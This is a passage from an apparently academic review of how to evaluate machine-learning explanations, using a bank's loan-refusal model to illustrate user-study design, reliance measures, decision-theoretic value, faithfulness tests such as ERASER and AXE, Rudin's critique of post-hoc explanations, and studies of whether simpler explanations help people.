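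The task must also be one where the explanation could matter. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) points out that people who can solve a problem unaided may never need the explanation, which makes comparisons meaningless. Its participants knew enough to follow an explanation but not enough to verify the answer themselves.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of whether people follow advice when they should. In 20 of them, participants made a decision before seeing the advice and again afterwards. Asking twice shows who changed their mind, but it may also alter behaviour. When Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked for first estimates, people who saw the model's formula corrected its errors better than in the earlier experiments. A bank whose officers normally see the model's advice at once should probably test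 them without asking for a decision first.

*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, recommends that studies include a group that sees no explanation and a group that sees random explanations. It also recommends registering studies in advance, so that researchers can't search the results for a favourable analysis.

### What to measure

*Accuracy gained* is the difference between the two groups in the percentage of correct decisions. If officers with the explanation judge 82% of applications correctly and officers without it judge 79%, the gain is three percentage points.

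In Doshi-Velez and Kim's forward simulation, the experimenter counts people's *correct predictions of the model's output*. Officers might predict the model's decision on 17 of 20 applications with the explanation and on 14 without it. If the output is a number, the experimenter can record how far the guess is from it. Someone who guesses $1.1 million for an apartment that the model prices at $900,000 is off by $200,000. Predicting a model well is only a step towards better decisions, since people may still use it badly.

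*Movement towards advice*, or weight of advice, needs two estimates from the same person:

weight of advice = |u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|

Here u₁ is the first estimate, m is the model's output and u₂ is the final estimate. An officer first puts the chance of repayment at 0.80, sees the model's 0.58 and settles on 0.69. The weight is 0.11/0.22, or 0.5. Without the first estimate, the bank couldn't distinguish an officer who moved to 0.69 from one who had thought 0.69 all along. The formula is undefined when the first estimate equals the model's output. It also ignores direction, so an officer who moved away from the model's output to 0.91 would get 0.5 too.

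The remaining measures suit yes-or-no decisions. Suppose an officer decides 100 applications before and after seeing the advice, and changes her mind only when the model disagrees with her:

| First decision | Advice | Applications | Final decision right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | 60 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 4 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 15 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 |

She disagrees with the model 30 times and switches to its answer in 21 of those cases, so her *switch rate* is 70%. She is right to switch 15 times and wrong 6 times, but the switch rate doesn't show this.

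*Overreliance* is acting on wrong advice, but researchers measure it in different ways. This officer ends up agreeing with 16 of the model's 20 wrong recommendations, or 80%. She had already made ten of those mistakes before seeing the advice, so the model didn't cause them. Some researchers therefore count only cases where she started out right, which gives 6 out of 10, or 60%. A formula in Raees and Papangelis's appendix divides the same six cases by all 30 disagreements, which gives 20%. *Underreliance*, or rejecting correct advice, also depends on the denominator. Her five cases are 6% of the model's correct recommendations, 25% of those where she started out wrong, and 17% of all disagreements. Two studies could report "overreliance" of 20% and 80% for identical behaviour, so the percentage is nearly useless without its denominator.

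Accuracy can also rise simply because people defer to the model more. The officer's final accuracy is 79%. An explanation that made her follow every recommendation would raise it to 80%, the model's own accuracy, but she would also accept all of the model's mistakes. The bank therefore needs separate results for right and wrong advice. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a related precaution in an experiment where people judged whether a person or an AI wrote a text. A pilot had suggested that some explanations pushed readers towards answering "human", so the analysis allowed each method's effect to differ between human and AI texts.

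Bilgic and Mooney's gap between the ratings before and after trying an item can be positive or negative. If a viewer expects to give a film four stars but gives it two after watching, the gap is +2, which means that the explanation oversold the film. Averaging can hide these errors, because gaps of +2 and −2 average to zero although the explanation misled both viewers. *The Effectiveness of Personalized Movie Explanations* (2008) distinguishes effectiveness from persuasion, which shows only in the first rating.

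### How much an explanation could be worth

A gain of three percentage points is hard to interpret alone because it may be most of what was achievable or only a small part. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) use decision theory to work out how large a gain is achievable.

They begin with a decision task, which consists of the possible actions, the possible states of the world, the probability of each state, and a payoff for each combination of action and state. In their main example, a doctor decides whether to order a biopsy. Ordering one has a payoff of 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, and not ordering one has a payoff of 0.5 either way.

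They then imagine an ideal reasoner who knows how likely each state is given any piece of information and always takes the action with the highest expected payoff. This reasoner's score with no information about individual patients is the baseline, R₀. The reasoner's score with all the available features X, such as a chest X-ray, is the rational benchmark, R(X). No one with only the same information can do better on average.

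In the biopsy task, a doctor who never orders a biopsy gets about 0.5, which is the baseline. With the features, the ideal reasoner orders one whenever the chance of disease exceeds 50%. Suppose 30% of patients have X-rays that indicate a 90% chance of disease, and the rest have a 20% chance. Ordering biopsies only for the first group gives an average of 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.62. The information is therefore worth 0.12, roughly a quarter of the baseline. These percentages are only illustrative, but Guo and colleagues estimated the same value of 0.12 from hospital records and X-rays.

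They define three values, each of which needs more data than the one before:

| Value | Definition | What the evaluator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical | R(X) − R₀ | Past cases with known outcomes |
| Human-complementary | R(X) − R(H) | Also, people's decisions without the explanation |
| Behavioural | Average payoff with the explanation minus average payoff without it | A randomised experiment |

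The theoretical value is the same for every explanation because it depends only on the task. If it is close to zero, no explanation can help much and the bank can skip the experiment. Guo and colleagues also ask how much of this value the ideal reasoner could obtain from an explanation alone. In the biopsy task, similar past cases gave more than LIME or SHAP, but all gave far less than 0.12.

R(H) is the score the ideal reasoner would get from seeing only the decisions people already make. The human-complementary value therefore measures the information those decisions leave unused. For the biopsy it was again about 0.12, which implies that the decisions had used almost none of the available information. But the "human" decisions came from a rule-based program applied to radiologists' reports, so we can learn little about doctors from this figure.

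The with-and-without experiment measures the behavioural value. If doctors averaged 0.53 without an explanation and 0.56 with it, the behavioural value would be 0.03, a quarter of the theoretical value. Evaluators can use the theoretical value as a benchmark, which Löfström and colleagues had looked for in fifteen surveys and not found. The behavioural value can be negative. It can also exceed the theoretical value if people without the explanation do worse than they would by ignoring the individual cases. Guo and colleagues regard the latter as a sign of a badly designed task, since telling people the base rate might have helped as much.

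The benchmark is less reliable for images and text than for a table of ten features. Every X-ray is different, so an ideal reasoner fitted to past cases could memorise each one and appear perfect. Guo and colleagues avoid this by grouping similar cases, which discards some information. They acknowledge that people who see the original images might then exceed the supposed upper limit.

### Why an ideal reasoner needs no explanation

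Guo and colleagues' Proposition 1 concerns explanations computed from the model's inputs and its prediction. If X is the features, Ŷ the prediction and Z the explanation, then

R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ)

An ideal reasoner who already has the features and the prediction gains nothing from the explanation. For the refused applicant's ten features and score of 0.58, the explanation program always returns the same explanation, so seeing it can't change the probability that the applicant will repay. With the same beliefs, the reasoner takes the same action and gets the same payoff. LIME samples at random and may return different explanations, but its random draws are unrelated to repayment. The formal proof uses a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell, which implies that one source of information is at least as useful as another for every decision if the second can be produced from the first.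 The features and prediction are therefore as useful without the explanation as with it, since the reasoner can compute the explanation or discard it.

By the same argument, an ideal reasoner who has all the model's inputs doesn't need its prediction either, because such a reasoner already knows how every combination of features relates to repayment. Banks lack that knowledge, so they use models to estimate the relationship. The proposition also doesn't apply to an officer who can't see some of the inputs. If the credit history is hidden from her, an explanation that mentions two missed payments gives her new information.

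So an explanation of this kind can help only people who fall short of the ideal, and Guo and colleagues describe how. Some people miss information that the features contain. An officer who has five minutes to review ten figures may overlook the card balance, and a LIME explanation that lists it near the top saves her from having to look for it. Others have sound beliefs but choose inconsistently, perhaps because they are tired or rushed. The explanation can help them judge when to trust the model. If it gives most of the weight to the age of the oldest credit account, which the officer knows is a poor guide for young applicants, she has a reason to doubt the score.

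Both routes require some prior knowledge. Someone who knows nothing about lending or the model has no grounds for doubting any prediction, and could benefit only if the explanation included direct information about the outcome, such as how likely the model was to be wrong. An explanation that shows no benefit in an experiment on the general public may therefore still help people who know the work. The participants were novices in 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed.

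If a shorter explanation helps, it is because people have limited time and attention. An ideal reasoner would read both long and short explanations instantly and need neither, so brevity has no theoretical advantage. The bank therefore has to observe people to find out how much brevity helps.

### Cost, tasks, payoffs and persuasion

Experiments on the public are fairly cheap. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues paid the 1,250 participants in their first experiment $2.50 each, about $3,100 in all. Professionals cost far more, and detecting small effects takes many decisions. The bank needs about 2,700 decisions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 79% to 82% at the usual 5% significance level. At 40 applications per officer, that is nearly 70 officers per group, and somewhat more because decisions by the same officer tend to be alike. Half the user studies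 in Nunes and Jannach's review had 54 participants or fewer. The bank can save money by first calculating the theoretical value from its records and then testing a few officers without explanations, stopping if either step shows little to gain. Replacing the officers with a language model would be even cheaper, but would show only how that model behaves.

A more serious objection is that results depend on the task. An explanation that helps loan officers catch bad refusals may not help an auditor, and a result about apartment prices may not carry over to loans. Computed scores don't have this limit, at least in theory. Guo and colleagues accept that an explanation's value depends on the task and ask researchers to state the task. That is reasonable for the loan officer but harder for a refused applicant who wants to know why, because their framework needs a true state of the world and a payoff,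 and it isn't obvious what either would be in her case. One could score her on whether her next application succeeds, but that leaves out whatever she is owed if she never applies again.

The payoffs may be uncertain even when the decision is clear. In the biopsy example, missing a disease has a payoff of 0.5, the same as sparing a healthy patient the procedure. Guo and colleagues chose 0.5 for demonstration, and a hospital would be unlikely to accept it. When payoffs are uncertain, they propose repeating the calculation for every threshold at which the decision-maker might switch actions. The bank's threshold is a repayment probability of 0.70, but another lender might use 0.60 or 0.80. If one explanation carries more usable information than another at every threshold, it does so for every possible set of payoffs. They also suggest reporting the lowest theoretical value across all thresholds,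 but this is less helpful because the lowest value is always zero. A bank with a threshold of zero lends to everyone and has no use for information. The bank would have to restrict the calculation to thresholds it might use.

Finally, an explanation may persuade people without informing them. When a model is usually right, people who follow its advice more often make better decisions, so reporting only average accuracy will make this persuasion look like a success. Including wrong advice and a placebo group in the experiment exposes most of this problem, but doesn't show whether the explanation is true. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* tested explanations on 693 people in 7,455 trials, after training on human decisions. If the only goal of such training is to improve the reader's decisions, an explanation that misdescribes the model can score as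 well as an accurate one, which would matter to an auditor, though perhaps not to a loan officer.

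## The case for checking faithfulness first and choosing other criteria by purpose

Some researchers check faithfulness first and reject any explanation that misdescribes the model. They then choose the other criteria for each remaining explanation based on its purpose.

Pinto and Paquette, in *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations*, argue that a useful explanation must meet minimum thresholds for both faithfulness and intelligibility. On this view, clarity can't make up for an explanation being largely false. Stumpf, Teso and Daly, in *Explainability in Focus*, report that participants in a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre, similarly wanted evaluators to establish that an explanation is technically sound before testing it on users.

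One reason to check faithfulness first is that users may not notice a false explanation. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) points out that the mere presence of an explanation can convince people, whether or not it is true. Another reason is that some people need the explanation as evidence about the model. For example, a developer who believes a false explanation of an error will fix the wrong thing.

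The law can also require accuracy. A US lender that refuses credit must tell the applicant the principal reasons, and the official interpretation of the rules requires these to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, add that Congress meant such notices to discourage discrimination. The notices can't do that if a lender can give a harmless reason for a decision it based on race.

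### Removing features and watching the score

Most tests of faithfulness change part of the input and check whether the output responds as the explanation implies. Two of the best known come from *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for models that read text:

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R)

Here x is the input, R is the set of words or features named in the explanation, and s is the model's score for the output it gave. If R contains what mattered, removing it should lower the score a lot, and keeping only R should lower the score very little. A good explanation therefore has high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency.

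A tester can delete words from a text, but most loan models need a value for every feature, so the tester usually "removes" a feature by giving it a reference value, such as the average applicant's. Suppose the average applicant's repayment score is 0.75. The model subtracts 0.12 if an applicant has missed payments, a high card balance or both, and another 0.05 for heavy debt. The refused applicant has all three problems and scores 0.58. Since the output is a refusal, s is 1 minus the repayment score, or 0.42.

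| Features named | Repayment score without them | Comprehensiveness | Repayment score with only them | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card balance | 0.58 | 0 | 0.63 | 0.05 |
| Existing debt | 0.63 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.12 |
| Missed payments and card balance | 0.70 | 0.12 | 0.63 | 0.05 |

The last explanation does at least as well as the others on both tests, but the tests rank the first two differently. Existing debt scores higher on comprehensiveness, because resetting the card balance changes nothing while the missed payments remain. Card balance scores higher on sufficiency, because it alone would be enough to get the applicant refused, whereas debt alone would leave her at 0.70 and the bank would lend.

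Neither test is faulty, because "card balance" could mean either that the refusal depended on the card balance, which is false, or that the card balance was enough for a refusal, which is true. Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight published tests in a common form and found that they differ in this way, among others. They conclude that requiring accuracy in general doesn't settle what an explanation claims, so the evaluator has to decide that from how the explanation is used.

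They apply this to a method that researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed for choosing the reasons in refusal notices. The method uses Shapley values to divide the difference between the applicant and an approved reference profile among the factors, then reports those with the largest shares. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of available credit raise the log-odds of default (a rescaled probability) by 4, but only when they occur together. Past delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The method assigns 2 to each of the first two factors, so a notice with room for two reasons names delinquency and inquiries. Correcting either of the omitted factors would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either of the named ones. If the lender had the applicant's credit use wrong, the notice would give her no reason to check it. Shanklin and colleagues offer no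 replacement rule, since looking at one factor at a time also fails when either of two problems is enough to trigger the same penalty, as in the table.

Removal tests are also open to cheating. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) added to text models a program that recognises inputs with missing words and changes the output only for those inputs. On one data set, this raised the comprehensiveness score of randomly chosen words from 0.05 to 0.65, while the model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, stayed at 58.2. Without the program, no genuine explanation method had scored above 0.16. A vendor that supplies both the model and the explanations could therefore pass the test with meaningless explanations.

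### Testing on real cases

Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, object that removal tests rely on artificial inputs. If a test replaces some of an applicant's features with averages, the result may resemble nobody the bank has ever seen, and how the model treats that input may reveal little about how it treats real applicants. They also reject comparing an explanation with an ideal one, which evaluators rarely have. For a simple weighted-sum model, the weights can serve as the ideal, but common scores check only the order and signs of the features. Those scores can't distinguish weights of 0.99 and 0.01 from weights of 0.99 and 0.98.

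Their alternative, AXE, uses only real cases. For each applicant, it takes the few features that the explanation ranks highest and finds the past applicants who are most similar on those features alone. It then uses the model's decisions about those past applicants to predict its decision about the current one. The AXE score is the share of these predictions that are right. If the model refuses people for missed payments, an explanation that ranks missed payments highest will match a refused applicant with people the model mostly refused too, whereas one that ranks an irrelevant feature highest will match her with a mix of refused and accepted applicants.

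Rawal and colleagues tested AXE on "fairwashing", the hiding of discrimination behind innocent explanations. They used ten models, two for lending and eight for criminal justice, that based their decisions on gender or race but were built to make LIME or SHAP name a decoy feature. AXE scored the true explanation above the false ones for all ten. A test that alters the named features and measures the change in output failed to do so for three models, and one that alters the unimportant features failed for seven. For the lending model built to fool LIME, the first of these tests gave the true explanation 0.032 and the false one 0.148, while AXE gave them 1.000 and 0.680. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) uses the same results to argue that AXE can help people choose between models that make similar predictions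 in different ways.

This is a good result, but AXE gives high scores to features that predict the model's output, even if the model doesn't use them. An explanation that names card balance could score almost as well as one that names missed payments if the two features are closely correlated, whichever one the model uses. The false explanations in the experiment scored only 0.68 to 0.77, so the decoys were fairly poor predictors. A decoy closely correlated with gender would be a harder test.

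### Rudin's dilemma

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that better tests would not solve the problem. Rudin treats an explanation as a second model that imitates the black-box model. If the two differ, the explanation is wrong somewhere, and the reader can't tell where. An explanation that agrees with the black-box model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%. If the two are identical, the explanation could replace the black-box model. On this argument, the bank should have built a transparent model in either case.

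Rudin adds that a second model can copy the first model's outputs and still be unfaithful to it. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to the scores of COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. The simple model depended on race, and ProPublica concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race, except to the extent that race correlates with age and criminal history. Rudin would call such models "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations.

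The recommendation to build transparent models is most attractive when they are as accurate as black-box models. Rudin's best example is a list of three rules that predicts reoffending in a Florida county about as well as COMPAS, which has more than 130 inputs. But transparent models are sometimes less accurate. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.917 for a black-box model and 0.900 for a transparent one. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.) Rudin suggests requiring anyone who introduces a black-box model to report how accurate transparent models are on the same task. This would show much the same gap between the two kinds of model as Rosenfeld's D.

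The dilemma is much weaker against explanations of single decisions. "With a card balance of 30% of the limit, you would have scored 0.71" can be exactly true, and the bank can check it by running the model once. It can't replace the model, because it doesn't cover other applicants, but an explanation can be incomplete without being false. Two of Rudin's criticisms of counterfactual explanations cast doubt on their usefulness rather than their faithfulness: the smallest change that reverses a decision may differ from person to person, and relevant facts may lie outside the database.

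*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) goes further and defends explanations that are only approximately true. Scientists learn from idealised models that are strictly false, and even a transparent model simplifies the world. But the defence depends on users knowing where the explanation departs from the model, so it doesn't cover a bank that prints three LIME weights with no warning.

An explanation's usefulness also depends on whether the people involved want the same thing. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) finds post-hoc explanations useful for debugging and scientific discovery, but of very little use when interests conflict. Several explanations may fit the same decision. A bank can give an applicant who disputes the outcome the one that is hardest to contest, but its developers have no reason to choose that way when debugging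 the model.

### Which criteria for which purpose

Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, asked people how important twelve criteria were for different uses of explanations, on a five-point scale. The 35 experts each considered one of five applications, such as loan evaluation or medical diagnosis. The 32 crowd workers, recruited for their investing experience, all considered an investment tool, after training on what the criteria meant. The experts' priorities varied with the use but not detectably with the application. These are the two groups' combined average ratings:

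| Use of the explanation | Faithfulness | Stability | Comprehensibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessing what a system can do | 4.10 | 4.06 | 4.24 |
| Deciding single cases | 4.22 | 3.88 | 4.07 |
| Adapting how a system is controlled | 4.31 | 4.09 | 3.72 |
| Learning about a domain | 4.24 | 4.27 | 4.19 |
| Auditing a model | 4.66 | 3.97 | 3.60 |

Stability ranked first of the twelve criteria for learning about a domain and seventh for deciding single cases. Liao and colleagues suggest that people want it when they hope to apply what they learn to other cases. This is plausible, but the gap is only 0.39 points, and the ratings are opinions about imagined tasks. Compactness, the criterion closest to simplicity, scored low, averaging 3.45 overall among experts and 2.98 among crowd workers. Both groups gave 4.25 to "translucence", which means that an explanation makes its limits clear. The defence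 of approximate explanations depends on translucence, but Liao and colleagues note that few current methods support it.

They propose using the ratings as weights, so that an evaluator could add up a method's weighted scores for each use. Faithfulness would then no longer be an entry test. For single decisions, where faithfulness has a weight of 4.22 and comprehensibility 4.07, a method could offset a one-point loss of faithfulness by gaining 1.04 points of comprehensibility. An evaluator who wants faithfulness to come first should apply the weights only to methods that have already passed the faithfulness test.

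The Dagstuhl participants started from Liao and colleagues' list and found it too technical. They thought some criteria were missing or poorly defined, including two that belong to user effort: cognitive load (the mental effort an explanation demands) and the number of explanations or interactions a user needs.

They also set different priorities for improving a model and auditing one. For improving a model, they put the resulting performance first, along with properties such as faithfulness, stability and whether the explanation suggests a fix. The experiment should compare developers who have explanations with developers who don't, and the satisfaction of end users matters less. For auditing, they considered performance and reliance irrelevant. An auditor needs to understand the system, so explanations should be faithful and stable, and should cover as many cases as possible. They also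 listed the auditor's self-reported trust in the system, which is a strange choice, since a good explanation of a discriminatory model ought to reduce that trust. These priorities came out of discussion, and nobody has yet shown that following them leads to better models or audits.

Choosing by purpose requires knowing what a method is for. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) proposes that every method come with a document stating its purpose. The sheet's five parts cover what the method can be applied to, how people interact with it, how usable its explanations are, what security and privacy risks it creates, and how it has been validated. Sokol and Flach filled one in for LIME. A bank could use such a sheet to see whether a method had been tested for use in refusal notices or only for helping developers find bugs.

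### Whether helping people requires faithfulness

Guo and colleagues value an explanation by how much it improves decisions. They hold that faithfulness is neither necessary nor sufficient for that, so they would not require an explanation to pass a faithfulness test first. Faithfulness clearly isn't sufficient, because a printout of every weight in the bank's neural network would be perfectly faithful but useless to a loan officer. This is why Pinto and Paquette require intelligibility too.

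Whether faithfulness is necessary depends on the question the reader has to answer. The loan officer wants to know whether the applicant will repay. An explanation that wrongly blames the card balance might still lead her to reopen the file and find a typing error, and if explanations like this reliably improved her decisions, they would be hard to call worthless. The auditor wants to know whether the model uses gender. In Guo and colleagues' terms, the unknown state of the world is then a fact about the model, and an explanation that hides this fact will lead to worse decisions. The bank therefore has good reason to insist on faithfulness for audits and refusal notices. When explanations given to its officers fail a faithfulness test, the bank has reason to examine the officers' decisions more closely, especially in cases where the model is wrong.

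## Are simpler explanations better?

Any explanation that a loan officer can read leaves out most of what a bank's neural network computes. Designers of explanation methods mostly assume that simpler explanations are better, at least up to a point. Testing that assumption requires a measure of simplicity, and there are several.

### Ways of counting

Evaluators measure the simplicity of a rule list by counting its rules and the conditions in each. They need both numbers because four rules with two conditions each have the same total number of conditions as two rules with four each.

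For a decision tree, they measure depth, the largest number of tests between the top of the tree and a final answer. A yes-or-no tree of depth three can have up to eight final answers, but each applicant's case passes through at most three tests. Depth is therefore a useful measure for an officer checking one refusal, while an auditor who has to read the whole tree would care more about the number of final answers.

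For feature attribution, the usual measure is the number of features with a non-zero weight. This ignores how unequal the weights are, so some evaluators also measure how concentrated they are. They drop the signs and divide each weight by the total, which gives each feature a share p. Two common formulas then apply:

entropy: H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Gini index: G = Σ (2i − n − 1) pᵢ / n

Here n is the number of features, and for the Gini index the shares run from smallest to largest. Low entropy and a high Gini index both mean that a few features have most of the weight. Suppose two explanations of the refusal each use five features:

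| Feature | Uneven explanation | Even explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Card balance | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Existing debt | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Income | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Years in job | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Non-zero weights | 5 | 5 |
| Entropy | 1.67 | 2.32 |
| Gini index | 0.50 | 0 |

For the uneven explanation, the Gini index is (−4 × 0.05 − 2 × 0.05 + 0 × 0.10 + 2 × 0.20 + 4 × 0.60) / 5 = 0.50. Its entropy is 1.67, the same as that of about 3.2 equally weighted features. By both formulas, the uneven explanation is simpler than the one with five equal weights. A loan officer might disagree, since "these five things mattered equally" is easier to remember than five different weights.

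### Familiar and obscure features

All these measures treat every feature as equally hard to understand. An applicant would probably struggle more with "revolving utilisation", "debt-service ratio" and "thin-file flag" than with income, savings, rent, age, years in the job and loan amount, even though the first list is half as long.

Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Explanations*, tried to measure this difference with their Feature Understandability Scale. People rate each feature on eight or nine items about how well they understand the feature, how it is measured and how it relates to the outcome. Averaging these ratings and reversing the scale gives each feature an obscurity score from 1 (clearest) to 5 (most obscure). Rossberg and colleagues then picked the ten most informative features in a data set and trained a model on the five clearest of those. For comparison,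 they trained another model on the five most informative features, regardless of clarity.

One data set was for predicting whether someone smokes. The ordinary procedure chose gender, age, triglycerides and two liver enzymes. The new one kept gender and age but replaced the rest with waist size, fasting blood sugar and LDL cholesterol. The average cost fell from 2.56 to 2.20, and a decision tree's accuracy fell from 76.05% to 75.57%. Across two data sets and two types of model, the change in accuracy ranged from a loss of 1.5 percentage points to a gain of 0.2. Rosenfeld's F penalty would not have reflected the improvement, because every model used five features.

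Raters found hearing in the left ear the most obscure feature in the smoking data, at 3.38, despite its ordinary name, probably because they didn't know the scale it was measured on. Counting features can also overstate how complex an explanation is. In the second data set, on phone customers, the software had split the type of contract into separate yes-or-no features. One explanation therefore used two of its five features to show that a customer's contract was neither monthly nor for one year, when a single feature could have shown that it was for two years.

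This is a promising way to correct a count, but the evidence is limited. Only 54 people gave usable ratings, their ratings of the same feature varied widely, and they rated their own understanding. Rossberg and colleagues have not yet tested whether the new explanations help anyone.

### Occam's razor and the taste for single causes

The traditional argument for simplicity is Occam's razor, the principle that an explanation should not assume more things than it needs. Newton defended a version of it by arguing that nature is simple. Modern defences rely on statistics. A complicated hypothesis can fit chance patterns in the data and so predict new cases badly. *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root* lists more accurate inference, better prediction and more efficient learning among the advantages that researchers claim for simplicity.

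These are reasons to prefer simple hypotheses when the truth is unknown. They apply much less to explanations of a model, because the bank can run its model as often as it likes. If the model uses eight features, an explanation that names three is not more likely to be true because it is short. The statistical argument still applies somewhat to methods such as LIME, which fit a small model to a sample of outputs and could fit chance patterns in that sample.

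*Simplicity and probability in causal explanation* (Lombrozo, 2007) studied whether people prefer simple explanations and whether they still do when the simple one is improbable. Students diagnosed an alien with two symptoms. One disease caused both symptoms, while two other diseases caused one each. When students weren't told how common the diseases were, 96% chose the single disease as the most satisfying explanation.

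In the next experiment, 144 students also learned how common each disease was. In the most extreme version, 50 of 750 aliens had the single disease, 610 had one of the two common diseases, and 620 had the other. If the diseases are independent, about two-thirds of aliens have both common diseases, so having both is ten times as likely as having the single disease. Yet 39% of the students who saw this version (seven of 18) preferred the single disease as the explanation. Overall, the students answered as though they had started out believing the simpler explanation was four times as likely as the other.

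In a third experiment, students saw individual aliens instead of figures, then estimated how common each disease was. In one version, the two-disease explanation was twice as likely as the single-disease one. Students who still chose the single disease estimated on average that 19% of aliens had it, while the other students estimated 8%. The true figure was 7%. Lombrozo argues that the first group overestimated because they had committed themselves to the simple explanation.

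People's preference for simple explanations is therefore a poor reason to supply them, because people will accept some explanations that are probably wrong. An applicant told that missed payments caused her refusal may be satisfied, but she may also overestimate how much missed payments matter. The preference isn't universal either. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations* tested 544 adults and found it strong when one cause competed with two to explain two separate effects, modest when two causes jointly produced one effect, and reversed under a third arrangement.

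Lombrozo's last experiment suggests a remedy. She told students how many aliens had each pair of diseases, so they no longer had to work out the probability themselves. When the odds were 2 to 3 against the single disease, only 17% chose it, compared with 61% of students who saw the same odds without the extra figures. A bank that issues short explanations could similarly state how much of the score each one accounts for.

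### Which kinds of complexity slow people down

In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) varied several kinds of complexity separately. Participants read rules that supposedly described which meals or medicines suited a particular alien, so nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Each question required them to predict the system's recommendation, check a recommendation against the rules, or work out whether a change to the alien's situation would alter the answer.

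The researchers varied the number of lines (2, 5 or 10), the number of terms in each rule's output (2 or 5), how often the same conditions recurred (2 to 5 times), and the number of new concepts (1, 3 or 5). A new concept is a combination of conditions that the rules use repeatedly. At the bank, it might be "overstretched", meaning heavy debt together with a high card balance. These are the estimated effects on the time people took to answer correctly:

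| Addition to the rules | Recipes | Medicines |
|---|---|---|
| One line | 1.0 s | 1.2 s |
| One output term | 1.6 s | 2.4 s |
| One new concept | 5.9 s | 6.0 s |
| One repetition of the conditions | 0.9 s | 1.9 s |

A new concept added as much time as five or six extra lines. New concepts had a clear effect in both settings, while repetition had no statistically significant effect in either. Giving a concept a name and defining it on a separate line made people 8 to 13 seconds slower than leaving the combination inside the rules. Shortening an explanation by inventing composite features may therefore slow people down, even though Rosenfeld would count each composite as one feature if users understand it.

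The kind of question affected response time at least as much as the length of the explanation. Going from two lines to ten added 8 or 9 seconds, but in the same experiments a question about a changed situation took 14 to 21 seconds longer than a prediction. A refused applicant who wants to know what to change is asking about a changed situation.

None of these variations had a clear effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues think this is because they told participants to put accuracy first, so participants took longer on harder explanations instead of making more errors. Another reason may be that they recruited 900 people but analysed only 367, mainly because the rest had failed the practice questions. The results therefore describe people who could already follow such rules, and longer rules might well cause more errors among those who can't.

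### Small and large models, shown and hidden

Speed matters less to the bank than whether its officers make better decisions. In their apartment-price experiments, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used a model with two or eight features and either showed or hid its formula. They measured several separate outcomes that people often group together as "understanding". The two-feature formula was easy to apply because it only added $350,000 per bathroom, $1,000 per square foot and a constant.

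People who saw the two-feature formula predicted the model's output with smaller errors than the other groups, both in the first experiment and in a repeat with 750 new participants and lower prices. People who saw the eight-feature formula made the largest errors. Showing the formula therefore helped when it was short but seems to have made predictions worse when it was long.

Being better able to predict the model's price didn't lead people to use the model better. On ordinary apartments, participants would have been more accurate if they had copied the model's price instead of adjusting it. But those with the visible two-feature model stayed no closer to its price than those with the hidden eight-feature model. A third experiment, with about 1,000 people, measured how far participants moved from their own first estimates towards the model's and again found no significant difference between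 these two groups. Participants with any of the models estimated prices more accurately than people without one. Among the presentations, only the visible eight-feature formula stood out, with the largest errors. The researchers had not planned this comparison, but the result held in both of the first two experiments.

Seeing the model's formula made people worse at detecting its errors. For the invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, people who saw the formula stayed closer to the model's inflated price than people who didn't. The number of features made no obvious difference. The researchers suspected that the formula distracted people from the odd layout, and tested this on 800 more people using only the two-feature model. Half of them saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The visible formula again made people worse at correcting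 the price when there was no warning, but the researchers found no significant difference when there was one.

An explanation as short as two numbers can still distract people from a mistake, and a short warning about the case helped more than the formula did. One limitation is that every participant saw all eight facts about each apartment, even when the model used only two, so the experiments varied the size of the model but not the amount of information about the apartment.

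### Decision trees of three depths

Zhang, Hall and colleagues at Cardiff University varied the size of the explanation in *Towards an Integrated Evaluation Framework for XAI* (2022). They asked 57 psychology students to match a supposedly almost perfect AI at sorting wines into two regions. Each wine had seven measurements. Some students had a decision tree that approximated the AI, with a depth of one, two or three, and the rest had no tree. All the students practised on sixty wines with feedback and then sorted sixty without it.

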